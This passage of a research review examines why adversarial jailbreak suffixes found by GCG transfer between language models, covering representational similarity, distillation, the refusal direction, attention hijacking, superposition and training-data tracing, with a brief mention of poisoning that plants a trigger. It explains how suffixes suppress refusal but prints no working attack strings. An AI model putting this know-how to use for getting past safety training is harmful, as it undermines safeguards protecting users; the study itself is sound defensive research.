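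The rank correlation between representational similarity, measured by CKA, and transfer was +0.91 within model families and −0.34 between them, so more similar pairs from different families showed slightly less transfer. Three other measures of similarity gave the same pattern, with correlations of +0.57 to +0.74 within families and −0.30 to −0.69 between them. Wertheizer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that shared representations cause transfer in general.

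The negative correlations may reflect differences in how well the models are defended. If Mistral is far easier to break than the other targets and is not especially similar to them, pairs that include it will have high transfer and low similarity. But the positive correlation within families could also have another cause, because related models share many things besides their representations.

Their defence experiment was meant to test whether similar activations cause transfer. They trained each target so that its activations for harmful prompts became less like another model's, with further training terms to preserve its refusals and ordinary answers. Transfer to Mistral fell from about 35% to about 1%. But transfer still fell to zero when they removed the term that reduced similarity and kept the others, so the experiment doesn't show that reducing similarity stopped the transfer. The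 similarity term did help keep the model usable, because without it the model refused many more harmless requests.

### Distillation on harmless answers

Comparing existing models can't show whether similarity causes transfer. Angell and colleagues came closer in their distillation experiment by making pairs of models more alike. They trained each of three student models on a teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and on 5,120 of the student's own refusals. Each teacher came from a different model family than its student. One pair was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student and a 27-billion-parameter Gemma teacher.

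Similarity rose quickly early in training and then levelled off. For the Gemma and Qwen pair, it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10–0.12. The benchmark jailbreaks also transferred better in all three pairs.

Angell and colleagues ran GCG on each student before and after distillation. The suffixes found after distillation transferred better to the teacher at every attack-strength threshold they examined. Because they used the same thresholds for both sets of suffixes, the improvement is unlikely to come only from the student becoming easier to attack.

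This is the best evidence that a change in training can cause transfer, and the change was small compared with pre-training. The student and teacher's original web text did not change, so greater overlap in that text cannot explain the improvement. The experiment does not settle whether greater similarity between the models caused it. The curves for transfer did not closely follow the curves for similarity, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. It is also possible that training on any fluent answers makes a student's jailbreaks more general. Training a student on a third model's answers would help test this. If transfer to the original teacher rose just as much, imitating that teacher would not be the reason.

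The experiment also doesn't show whether the student picked up features that the teacher had learned from the web or patterns peculiar to the teacher. Distillation helps to explain the high rate on GPT-3.5 in 2023, but it explains the other 2023 rates less well. Single suffixes still worked on about a third of the requests to PaLM-2, which had no known link of this kind to Vicuna, although this count allowed PaLM-2 eight attempts at each answer.

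Distillation within a family, such as training a smaller Llama model on a larger one's answers, had almost no effect on similarity. Angell and colleagues point out that smaller models in a family have often already learned from larger ones or from the same data. This makes the high transfer within the Qwen family hard to interpret, because the Qwen models may share web text, design, a tokenizer and post-training data, and may have been trained on each other's outputs.

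### Attacks on inputs and on internal representations

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its internal representation of that input. They argue that input attacks, which include adversarial strings, can transfer between models with different weights, but that representation attacks mostly cannot unless the two models' representations are aligned.

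Their mathematical example has two networks that compute exactly the same function in different internal coordinates. The first network turns an input x into activations φ(x) and then into an output:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Suppose one network has activations φ(x) and output weights w, and a second has activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and output weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The second network's output is (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x), which is the same as the first's for every input. An attack on the input therefore transfers perfectly between them.

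Suppose the attacker adds a vector δ directly to the activations. The first network's output changes by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These are equal only if Q preserves δ's component along w. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging vector of its length, the ratio of the second change to the first is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. This ratio averages zero and has variance 1/H, where H is the number of internal dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, its average size is about 0.012, so the effect on the second network is typically about 1% of the effect on the first, and half the time it is in the opposite direction. The chance that it reaches a tenth of the original effect is less than three in a billion.

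Gupta and colleagues attacked eight language models with soft prompts, which are vectors that are placed before the input and need not correspond to any tokens. Soft prompts that worked on one model nearly always failed on other models with the same number of dimensions. But they transferred consistently among 13 fine-tuned versions of the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

How similar the models appeared in this experiment depended on the measure. For the fine-tuned versions, activations on the same inputs had an average cosine above 0.9, and CKA was above 0.99. For independently developed models, the cosine was below 0.05, but CKA ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99. Two models can therefore arrange inputs in almost the same pattern while using unrelated coordinates. A soft prompt needs matching coordinates to transfer, but an ordinary string doesn't, because each model converts it into its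 own coordinates.

Gupta and colleagues also ran GCG on pairs of models that accept both images and text, and tested the resulting suffixes on 14 others. These changes to the input transferred unreliably, with success ranging from 0% to 100% even for a single suffix. There was some sign of better transfer between models built on the same language model.

The argument assumes what the shared-feature hypothesis is meant to explain. In the mathematical example, both networks give the same output for every input, including noise. Gupta and colleagues suggest that real models come close to this because they learn similar functions from similar data. But similar training data mainly constrain how models respond to text like the training text. Two models could give the same output for nearly every ordinary sentence and still respond differently to a string unlike anything in their training data.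 If they respond to it similarly, the reason could be shared features, similar architectures, or hidden meaning in the string.

### Separating training data from everything else

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, directly tested how shared training data affects the similarity between models. They trained pairs of models on datasets that shared a chosen proportion of their examples, from none to all, and compared the models with CKA. The models included image classifiers and small language models trained on Shakespeare or on simple children's stories. Pairs that shared more data were more similar in nearly all the settings.

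Wertheizer and colleagues cite this work as showing that overlap also increases transfer. But the language models in this experiment were trained only on Shakespeare and have no safety training for a suffix to overcome, so we can't infer from them what happens with jailbreaks. The findings that overlap raises similarity and that similar models share weak points are, even together, only weak evidence that overlap increases transfer. If overlap and similarity have a correlation of 0.5, and so do similarity and transfer, the correlation between overlap and transfer can still be anything from −0.5 to 1.

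*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to the missing test. Chang and colleagues started with 75 models, each with 1 billion parameters, that another team had pre-trained on 25 data recipes, with three separate training runs per recipe. Each recipe was a corpus with its own sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. Chang and colleagues then gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, which produced 150 models of the same design.

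Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For each pair of models, Chang and colleagues calculated the correlation r between their non-refusal rates across the prompts. With only 20 answers to each prompt, even identical models' rates would not correlate perfectly, so they corrected for this noise by dividing r by √(ρ₁ρ₂). ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how consistent each model's rates are between one half of its answers and the other, adjusted to estimate the consistency of rates based on all 20.

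The last column of the table shows how many of the prompts that got past one model's refusals at least 90% of the time did the same to the other model.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Prompts that also reliably break the other model |
|---|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The same data recipe, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the recipe nor the run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

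A separate pre-training run lowered the correlation by 0.173, while also changing the data recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues also repeated a pre-training run with the same starting weights and data order. The repeats correlated with the original and with each other at an average of only 0.844. Tiny numerical differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations seem to be enough to make two runs diverge.

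This is a problem for the second claim of the shared-feature hypothesis, that separately trained models learn the same non-robust features. The models had the same data, architecture and safety training, but still differed noticeably in which jailbreaks worked on them. Much of their remaining agreement probably reflects how strong the jailbreak templates and how harmful the requests were, since some templates work on almost any model. When Chang and colleagues subtracted the average effects of template and request on a suitable subset of prompts, the advantage of sharing a training run grew from 0.210 to 0.525.

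The small effect of the data recipe is weaker evidence against the fourth claim, because the 25 recipes overlap. Some are different filtered versions of the same sources, so two models with different recipes may have learned from many of the same pages. The recipe did account for about 49% of the differences in how often models broke, although this figure is very uncertain. Chang and colleagues could also identify a model's recipe from its pattern of broken prompts in 24 of 50 cases, compared with 2 expected by chance.

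The prompts were also readable jailbreaks from public benchmarks, not strings found by search. Searched strings might depend more on the individual run, because GCG can fit them to details of one model's weights. They might also depend more on the data, if they exploit rare fragments of web text that readable jailbreaks don't use. The models are also small, and larger ones may agree more, since Angell's results show a tighter relation among large models.

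No published study seems to have tested whether adversarial strings found by search transfer between models trained on separate corpora. Such a test would use models with the same architecture, tokenizer and safety training, and corpora that share none, half or all of their documents. It would need several training runs at each level of overlap, because Chang's results show that a single pair of models can differ considerably by chance. Researchers would search for strings on each model, keep those of similar strength, and compare how often they worked on the other models.

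Two corpora can share boilerplate even if they have no documents in common, so the experiment would also need corpora of different kinds, such as web pages and printed books. If strings transferred as well between a model trained on web pages and one trained on books as between two models trained on web pages, shared web text would not explain the transfer.

Chang and colleagues have released the weights of their models, so a partial version of this test needs no new pre-training. Researchers could run GCG on these models and compare transfer between runs of the same recipe with transfer between different recipes, ranking the pairs of recipes by how much training text they share.

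## What adversarial strings do inside a language model

Success rates show whether a string works on a second model, but not how it works on either one. To find out how, researchers have recorded models' activations on harmful requests with and without an adversarial suffix. Most of these studies track the strength of a single internal signal that leads the model to refuse.

### The refusal direction

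Whatever decides between refusing and complying must reach the activations at the marker tokens between the user's text and the reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the signal there by comparing 128 harmful instructions with 128 harmless ones. For each layer l and marker position i, they computed

r(l, i) = mean of x(l, i) over harmful instructions − mean of x(l, i) over harmless instructions

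where x(l, i) stands for the activations of token i at layer l. Every combination of layer and position gives a candidate direction. They kept the one that controlled refusals best on a separate set of instructions while changing the model's other behaviour least.

They repeated this for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The chosen direction helps cause refusals, since erasing it from a model's activations made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests too, including one about the benefits of yoga.

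Arditi and colleagues then examined one adversarial suffix on a small Qwen model. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with random tokens of the same length. The activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain instructions and for those with random tokens. With the adversarial suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless instructions. Random tokens did not weaken the refusal signal, which is further evidence against the idea that any strange text can exploit a gap in safety training. But the experiment covers only one suffix and one model.

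It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it might stand for harm or danger instead of refusal. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues later found families of directions that control refusal, and that other experiments separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A model can apparently still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing.

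*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) reports a similar result for several kinds of successful attack on two Llama models, including GCG suffixes and readable jailbreaks. The attacks suppressed certain components in the early layers, but others in the middle layers kept responding to the harmful content. The suffixes therefore seem to interrupt the step from recognising harm to refusing. If they worked by making the request appear to mean something harmless, the middle-layer responses should have faded too.

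### Which suffixes work on other prompts

Ball and colleagues measured the refusal direction's role on a much larger scale, using four models (Qwen2.5-3B, Vicuna-13B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B) and 100 harmful prompts. For each prompt and model, they ran GCG 100 times from different random starting points, which gave 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 prompts, for a total of 990,000 combinations per model. Another language model judged the answers, and its labels matched a person's labels in 98.65% of 2,000 sampled cases.

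Let v be the refusal direction, a the activations for a prompt alone, and a′ the activations for the same prompt with a suffix. Ball and colleagues define three quantities:

- Refusal connectivity, a · v, is how strongly the prompt alone activates the refusal direction.
- Suffix push, a · v − a′ · v, is how far the suffix moves the activations away from refusal.
- Orthogonal shift is the length of the part of a′ − a that is perpendicular to v.

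For example, take v = (1, 0), a = (5, 2) and a′ = (1, 5). The refusal connectivity is 5, the suffix push is 5 − 1 = 4, and the orthogonal shift is 5 − 2 = 3.

They also used the model's activations to measure how similar in meaning each new prompt was to the one for which GCG had found the suffix. The table gives the results of a logistic regression with all four quantities. Each number is the change in the log-odds of success when that quantity rises by one standard deviation and the others are at their averages.

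| Quantity | Qwen2.5-3B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 3.04 | 3.45 | 3.62 | 1.03 |
| Refusal connectivity | −1.46 | −4.83 | −1.47 | −0.26 (not significant) |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.57 |
| Similarity of the two prompts | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

The regression also gives a baseline for each model, so these coefficients can be converted into probabilities. On Qwen, an average suffix has about a 2.9% chance of working on an average new prompt. A push one standard deviation larger raises this to about 39%. On Llama 3.2, the same change raises the chance only from 0.14% to 0.39%, so successes can be very rare even when the relation is strong.

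Similarity between prompts alone accounted for at most 4.8% of the variation in success, whereas the three quantities based on the refusal direction together accounted for 19% to 69%. A suffix found for one topic therefore does not depend much on that topic. This is evidence against the suffix having a hidden meaning specific to the request, but it could still contain a hidden general instruction, such as a garbled demand to begin by agreeing.

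The strong result for suffix push partly follows from the method. Researchers select the refusal direction because it controls refusal, so a suffix that stops a model from refusing will very probably lower the activations along it. Ball and colleagues also measured the push on the same prompt-suffix combinations whose success they were predicting. The regression shows where the effect occurs, but not why a particular sequence of tokens produces a large push.

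Wertheizer and colleagues found that suffixes that had done poorly at making the chosen opening likely worked on other prompts 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for suffixes that had done well. This suggests that the push away from refusal is not quite what GCG optimises. Wertheizer and colleagues think the well-optimised suffixes overfitted to their source prompts. If so, a general weakening of refusal may carry over to other prompts, while the later steps of the search may add details that matter only for one request.

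Ball and colleagues ran the same kind of regression on transfer between models, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. For suffixes taken from Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the pattern resembled the one for Qwen's own suffixes, with coefficients of 1.34 for push and −1.26 for connectivity. For suffixes taken from Qwen to the better-defended Llama 3.2, no coefficient was significant, because almost none of the suffixes succeeded. The data therefore cannot show whether Qwen's suffixes fail on Llama because they push too weakly.

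### Attention drawn away from the request

A suffix can reach the last tokens before the reply only through attention, the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. A head gives every earlier token a score s, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and passes on a weighted sum of information from those tokens. The weight of token j is

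e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_k), summed over all tokens k

Attention weights have a fixed total, so when one token gets more attention, the others get less. Suppose a head passes on signs of harm from a ten-token request, where each token has a score of 2. Ten suffix tokens follow, each with a score of 0. The request gets 88% of the attention. If one suffix token's score rises to 6, the request's share falls to 15%, even though its own scores have not changed. The head now passes on the signs of harm about a sixth as strongly as before.

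Arditi and colleagues examined the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction in the Qwen model they tested. These heads normally attended to the harmful instruction. Adding the adversarial suffix shifted their attention to the suffix and greatly reduced their contribution to refusal. Random suffixes did not have this effect.

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif studied the route in more detail in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), mainly using Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. By blocking attention between chosen parts of the input and copying activations from one run into another, they found that the jailbreaks depended on information flowing from the suffix to the marker tokens just before the reply. They then scored how strongly a suffix dominated attention's contribution at those tokens. GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as other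 suffixes.

Suffixes that worked on more prompts also tended to dominate more. At layer 20, the correlation between dominance and universality was 0.55, so dominance accounts for about 30% of the variation in universality. When Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the flow from the suffix to the markers, the attack's success fell by a factor of 2.5 to 10. This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, but they did not examine how the flow relates to directions such as the refusal direction.

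*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (ICML 2026) connects the two findings. An attention sink is a token that draws far more attention than its content seems to justify. The token that marks the start of a text is usually a sink, and punctuation and chat markers can be too. Tokens in adversarial suffixes also tend to become sinks. Weakening these sinks cut attack success by up to 84%. The sinks altered activations along the refusal direction, and the changes built up across layers until the refusal signal was weak.

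Attention sinks might explain why adversarial strings transfer even between models that share no training text. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) argues that certain computations require sinks in any transformer whose attention weights must add up to 1. If so, models with this design would have sinks whatever text they were trained on, and a string that exploits sinks might work on many of them.

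The training data still have some influence. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that sinks disappear when a model trains on too little text. It also reports that when every training sequence had the same token in a fixed position, such as the second or third, the sink formed on that token instead of the first. The design may therefore make sinks likely, while regularities in the data determine which tokens become sinks. To understand adversarial strings, it would help to know whether models trained on different text form sinks on the same punctuation marks and word fragments.

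A suffix with a recognisable meaning can also dominate a prompt. When Zhao and colleagues added their suffix for numbered points to a harmful request, the activations of Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.78 with those for the suffix alone. The suffix outweighed the request even though it carried a format that people can recognise in the answers. A learned feature can therefore take effect through attention, so finding that a suffix works through attention does not rule out such a feature.

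### Interference between packed features

Superposition could explain vulnerability even if the data contain no non-robust features. Language models are under pressure to pack concepts tightly. Llama 3 8B, for instance, has 4,096 internal dimensions, but its final layer must distinguish more than 128,000 tokens, as Stevinson and colleagues point out. At most 4,096 directions can be at right angles to one another, so many of the token directions must overlap.

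One arrangement in *Toy Models of Superposition* has five features in two dimensions, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. If each direction has length 1, the dot product is cos 72° ≈ 0.31 for neighbouring features and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 for features further apart. When only one feature is active, with strength 1, its own reading is 1 and no other reading exceeds 0.31. The network can ignore the other readings by setting a threshold above 0.31.

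Suppose an attacker activates features 2 and 5 together, a combination that almost never occurs in the training data. Network A has the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 around the pentagon. Network B has them in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4.

| Feature | Active in the input? | Reading in network A | Reading in network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0.62 | −1.62 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.19 | 1.31 |
| 3 | No | −0.50 | −0.50 |
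| 4 | No | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.19 | 1.31 |

In network A, features 2 and 5 are on either side of feature 1. When both are present, their sum points exactly at feature 1, so the network registers feature 1 most strongly, though it is absent, and barely registers the two that are present. The mistake comes only from the way the network stores the features. The data need not link features 2 and 5 to feature 1, and all five can be sensible features that people would recognise. More data may not help, because even with unlimited data such a network can perform best by packing its features together, despite the interference.

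Network B reads the same input correctly. Rotating the whole pentagon would change none of the readings, so transfer depends on the order of the features around it. If every order were equally likely, features 2 and 5 would both be next to feature 1 in one network out of six. In the other five, the attack would push the reading of feature 1 below zero.

Superposition therefore predicts transfer only if something makes separately trained networks arrange their features similarly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, correlations in the data have this effect. The networks tended to use perpendicular directions for features that occur together, which keeps them from interfering, and opposite directions for features that never do. Stevinson and colleagues got their lowest transfer rate, 5%, when the inputs were independent, and their highest, 98%, when correlations fixed the order of all the classes.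 The rate was 33% when the inputs were linked in pairs, which fixes only part of the arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues also gave some toy networks as many dimensions as classes. These networks stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples, so removing superposition removed the vulnerability in this setting. The results for image classifiers were less clear. With two dimensions for ten classes of photographs, the overlap between classes predicted how an attack would affect the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still existed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability, but they do not claim it is the only cause.

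Gorton and Lewis (2025) make a bolder case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. When they packed 100 features into 20 dimensions, vulnerability generally rose with the amount of superposition, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they had to measure superposition indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations down into a few active features at a time. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign that such networks have less superposition. Strong attacks also raised the average number of active features in the network's last stage from 126 to 351.

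Either superposition or non-robust features could explain the larger number of active features, since an attack that adds many small predictive patterns to an image would also activate more features. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they cannot change the amount of superposition in a real network to measure the effect on its robustness. They also did not test language models.

The image relabelling experiment, in which a network learned to classify ordinary photographs from perturbations alone, is harder to explain by superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits", but they did not test this. In the pentagon example, a second network trained on the attacker's inputs would learn that features 2 and 5 together mean feature 1. That rule is useless on ordinary data, where feature 1 appears without them. A network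 could learn something useful from the perturbations only if they contained real non-robust features of the new class. Interference better fits Nakkiran's result, in which a second network learned nothing from adversarial images, though the interference would have to be specific to one network.

For language models, superposition and the shared-feature hypothesis predict different relations between training data and transfer. Under superposition, the correlations that shape how a model arranges its features would be broad, such as which subjects and styles tend to occur together. Two large collections of English text could share these correlations even if they had no pages or boilerplate in common, so transfer would fall only slightly as the overlap in documents shrank. Transfer could also vary between training runs on identical data wherever the correlations do not fully determine the arrangement.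 Chang and colleagues found a somewhat similar pattern, with a small effect of the data recipe and a larger one of the training run, but they used readable jailbreaks and did not measure superposition.

### Evidence that would trace the effect to training text

Studies of model internals have found fairly consistently that an adversarial suffix draws attention at the last tokens before the reply and weakens the refusal signal. A non-robust feature learned from web text could do this, but so could interference, a tendency to form attention sinks, or a garbled instruction. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to connect the internal effects to the model's training data.

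One way to distinguish non-robust features from interference is to identify the features that a suffix activates and find ordinary passages that activate them too. If those passages usually come before helpful, compliant text, such as a list of instructions, and a small edit that preserves their meaning switches the features off, that would be good evidence of a non-robust feature from the data. If the suffix instead activates a combination of features that hardly ever occurs in the corpus, and each feature alone has little effect on refusal, interference is more likely.

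Retraining would be a more decisive test. Researchers could remove the suspected pattern from a corpus, pre-train a second model on what remains, and give both models the same safety training. If a suffix pushed the first model away from refusal but not the second, and the result held over several training runs, that would suggest the data was the cause. If the suffix pushed both models away equally strongly, that would be evidence against that pattern as the cause.

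The alternative explanations also make predictions. If interference is responsible, a model trained on the same text but with more internal dimensions should be harder to manipulate with suffixes of the same length, unless it uses the extra dimensions to store more features. If sinks are responsible, replacing the suffix with unrelated tokens that attract as much attention should preserve much of the effect. Arditi and colleagues' random suffixes do not test this, because they did not attract as much attention. The sink explanation also predicts that suffixes will transfer poorly to models whose attention weights do not have to add up to 1, even if those models were trained on the same text.

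A cheaper experiment would compare a chat model with the pre-trained model it came from. The pre-trained model seldom refuses, but researchers can still measure whether a suffix moves its activations along the chat model's refusal direction. If the suffix moves both models' activations similarly, the response to it predates safety training. That response could come from the web text or the architecture, so to tell which, researchers would also have to compare models of the same design pre-trained on different kinds of text.

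## Methods for detecting non-robust features in text

To attribute an adversarial string to a non-robust feature, researchers have to show that the string exploits a pattern in the training data, identify the pattern, and check that an edit can undo it without changing the meaning. No existing method does all three for a language model. In labelled datasets, mutual information and the z-test find single words that predict a label, but web text has no labels, and a pattern may involve more than one word.

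### Comparing retrained copies

The ensemble test of Crawford and colleagues separates data features from adversarial bugs in image classifiers without identifying the feature. It takes an input x and its altered version x′ and compares how retrained copies of the attacked network respond to them. If f̃(x) is the average of the copies' output probabilities for x, the score is

JS_Δ = JS(f̃(x), f̃(x′)) / ρ

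JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The scale ρ is the average distance between the outputs for two unaltered inputs, one from the original class and one from the class the attacker wanted. A score near 1 means the alteration changes the copies' outputs about as much as a real change of class would, while a score near 0 suggests an adversarial bug.

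Suppose there are two classes, and the copies assign an average "dog" probability of 90% to a dog photograph and 10% to a frog photograph. The distance between these outputs is 0.73. If an altered dog photograph still gets 85%, its distance from the original is 0.064 and its score is 0.09. If it gets 30%, its score is 0.75. The choice of threshold is a judgement. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 cuts the share of bugs at the smallest perturbation size from 64.3% to 23.1%.

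A second check is to randomly crop, flip, rotate and recolour the images. About 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept their wrong label after these changes, while about 86% of the deliberately non-transferable ones reverted. This check needs no retrained copies, but it works only for networks trained with the same changes, and the result depends on how strong the changes are.

No published work seems to have run the ensemble test on adversarial suffixes, so this design for a text version is inferred. Because a reply has too many possible wordings to compare full distributions, experimenters could instead estimate how often each copy refuses a request with and without the suffix, using random tokens of the same length as a control. The scale ρ would be the average distance between harmful requests the copies refuse and harmless ones they answer. The augmentation check would be hard to adapt,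 because pre-training does not normally teach a language model to ignore small edits. Removing one token also breaks most nonsense prompts, whether or not they use a feature of the data.

Researchers would also have to train each copy from scratch, including pre-training. If they repeated only the safety training, every copy would inherit the flaws of the same pre-trained model, and they would count those flaws as features of the data. Chang and colleagues found that this inheritance is strong. In all 75 cases, they could use the prompts that broke one model to identify the other model built on the same pre-training run. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for 67% of pairs that shared a pre-training run, compared with 27% of pairs that shared only the data recipe.

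Crawford and colleagues assume that retrained networks make similar decisions, and they warn that this assumption may fail where performance varies between runs. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured such variation in language models. They trained enough small Pythia models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, to have ten runs of each size on the same corpus. Agreement between runs on multiple-choice questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. Small models guess on hard questions, which probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Still, if runs differ this much on ordinary questions, a low ensemble score could mean that the string exploits either a bug or a real pattern in the data that only some runs learned.

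Training several copies of a large model also takes a lot of computing time. Chang and colleagues cite ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model that each took about 15,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip. Four copies would take 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years on one chip. Each run used 210 billion tokens, according to van der Wal and colleagues. Training a model of the same size on 4.6 trillion tokens, the amount used for the open model OLMo-2-32B, would take about 22 times as long.

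Experimenters could save compute by using existing models. The PolyPythias are public but have had no safety training. *DataDecide* (2025), the source of Chang's base models, offers models in 14 sizes, up to 1 billion parameters, so experimenters could also check how the score changes with model size.

### Searching the training corpus

If a string contains pieces of web text, a search of the training corpus should find them. The search takes the string and an index of the corpus, and returns a count for each piece and the documents that contain it. Infini-gram, the usual index, sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows it, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other. Finding a phrase among 4.6 trillion sorted positions takes about 42 steps, since each step halves the range. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used public indexes of the pre-training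 corpora for OLMo-2 and Pythia, and a query took about 30 milliseconds.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses this index to trace a model's replies to its training data. For each position in a reply, the tool finds the longest span starting there that also occurs in the training data. It keeps the spans least likely to occur by chance, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance. It covers 3.2 billion documents and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average reply.

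One could give it an adversarial string instead of a reply, but it drops spans that begin or end in the middle of a word, and spans with a full stop or line break anywhere but at the end. Many adversarial strings are full of such fragments. It also merges overlapping spans, so a highlighted passage may not occur anywhere in the corpus. SimpleTrace, a variant described in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), merges spans only if the combined text also occurs in the corpus.

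Short matches are weak evidence of a real pattern in a corpus this large. Suppose two tokens each make up one in 100,000 tokens of the corpus. If tokens were independent, the pair would occur about 4.6 trillion × 10⁻¹⁰ = 460 times by chance. The expected count for three such tokens in a row would be only 0.005, so even one match would suggest a real pattern.

A matched fragment is a feature only if it predicts something. To test this, researchers can check what text follows the fragment in the retrieved documents, and whether the same kind of text follows other fragments as often. This is the counting method used for labelled datasets, with the following text in place of the label. Even a strong association does not show that the model learned it, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading their matches as causes of a reply.

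The search also misses a good deal. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* points out that an exact count is a minimum, because a curly quotation mark or a moved line break produces a different token sequence. A count of zero may only mean that the query failed, and the OLMo-2 index leaves out the last stage of pre-training. The search cannot find patterns without fixed words, such as the grammatical templates that Shaib and colleagues studied. The nonsense prompts of Rakotonirina and colleagues contain few token pairs from the Pile, but they could still contain such looser patterns.

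### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Influence functions can in principle find looser patterns, because they compare the effects of texts on the model's weights and not their wording. The inputs are a trained model, a query z′ (a prompt with a reply) and a set of training examples. For each example z, the output is an estimate of how much worse the model would do on the query if it had trained without z:

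I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on a text, and ∇L is the gradient of that error with respect to the weights. H is the Hessian, which measures the curvature of the average training error with respect to the weights.

A model with one weight, θ, shows how this works. If its error on a number z is ½(θ − z)², training sets θ to the average of the training numbers, say 10, and H is 1. The gradient is 10 − 12 = −2 for the query 12 and −4 for a training example of 14, so the example's influence on the query is their product, 8. Removing the 14 from n examples lowers the average by about 4/n and raises the error on the query by about 8/n. An example of 7 has an influence of −6, so the model would do slightly better on the query without it.

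For a language model, H has too many entries to compute, so every practical method approximates it. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library with several of these methods. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used the library in *Under the Influence* to check whether three of the methods find the right examples. They removed every sentence with a certain grammatical pattern from a corpus, then trained one small GPT-2-type model on the full corpus and another on the rest. They kept only the test sentences that the first model handled correctly and the second did not. An accurate method should rank the removed sentences as the most influential for these test sentences.

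With the largest models, up to 86% of the ten top-ranked examples had the right pattern when it was "there are" with a quantity word such as "few". For reflexives such as "himself", the best figure was 30%. In a second experiment, which used facts, at most 35% of the top examples mentioned both entities involved. BM25, a keyword-ranking formula that uses no model, found the reflexives every time but did worse than the best influence method on most other tests. Keyword search may therefore work better when a single word identifies the pattern.

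Many of the wrong examples were related to the right ones. For example, a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" could support "the boy hurt himself". For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top examples for a fact mentioned only one of its two entities. An influence search on an adversarial string would probably also return a mixture of closely related examples, and someone would have to work out what they have in common.

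Sindlinger and colleagues ranked examples by the difference in influence between a correct sentence and an almost identical incorrect one. The equivalent for a suffix would be to compare influence on a compliant reply to a harmful request, once with the suffix and once with random tokens. Such a query might mostly return documents about the topic of the request. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Influence* that queries based on a single text favour surface similarity. They replace the model's error on the query with its activation along a chosen internal direction, such as one that represents malicious behaviour. The refusal direction would be the obvious choice for jailbreaks, but they did not test it.

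Their fastest approximation measures how far each training example points along the direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. At those speeds, processing the 3.2 billion documents used to train OLMo-2-32B on the same hardware would take about 6 years with the approximation and 118 years with influence functions. Researchers therefore work with samples, which can miss rare patterns. If 250 of the 3.2 billion documents were poisoned, which was enough to plant a trigger in Souly and colleagues' models, a random sample of 5 million documents would contain 0.4 of them on average.

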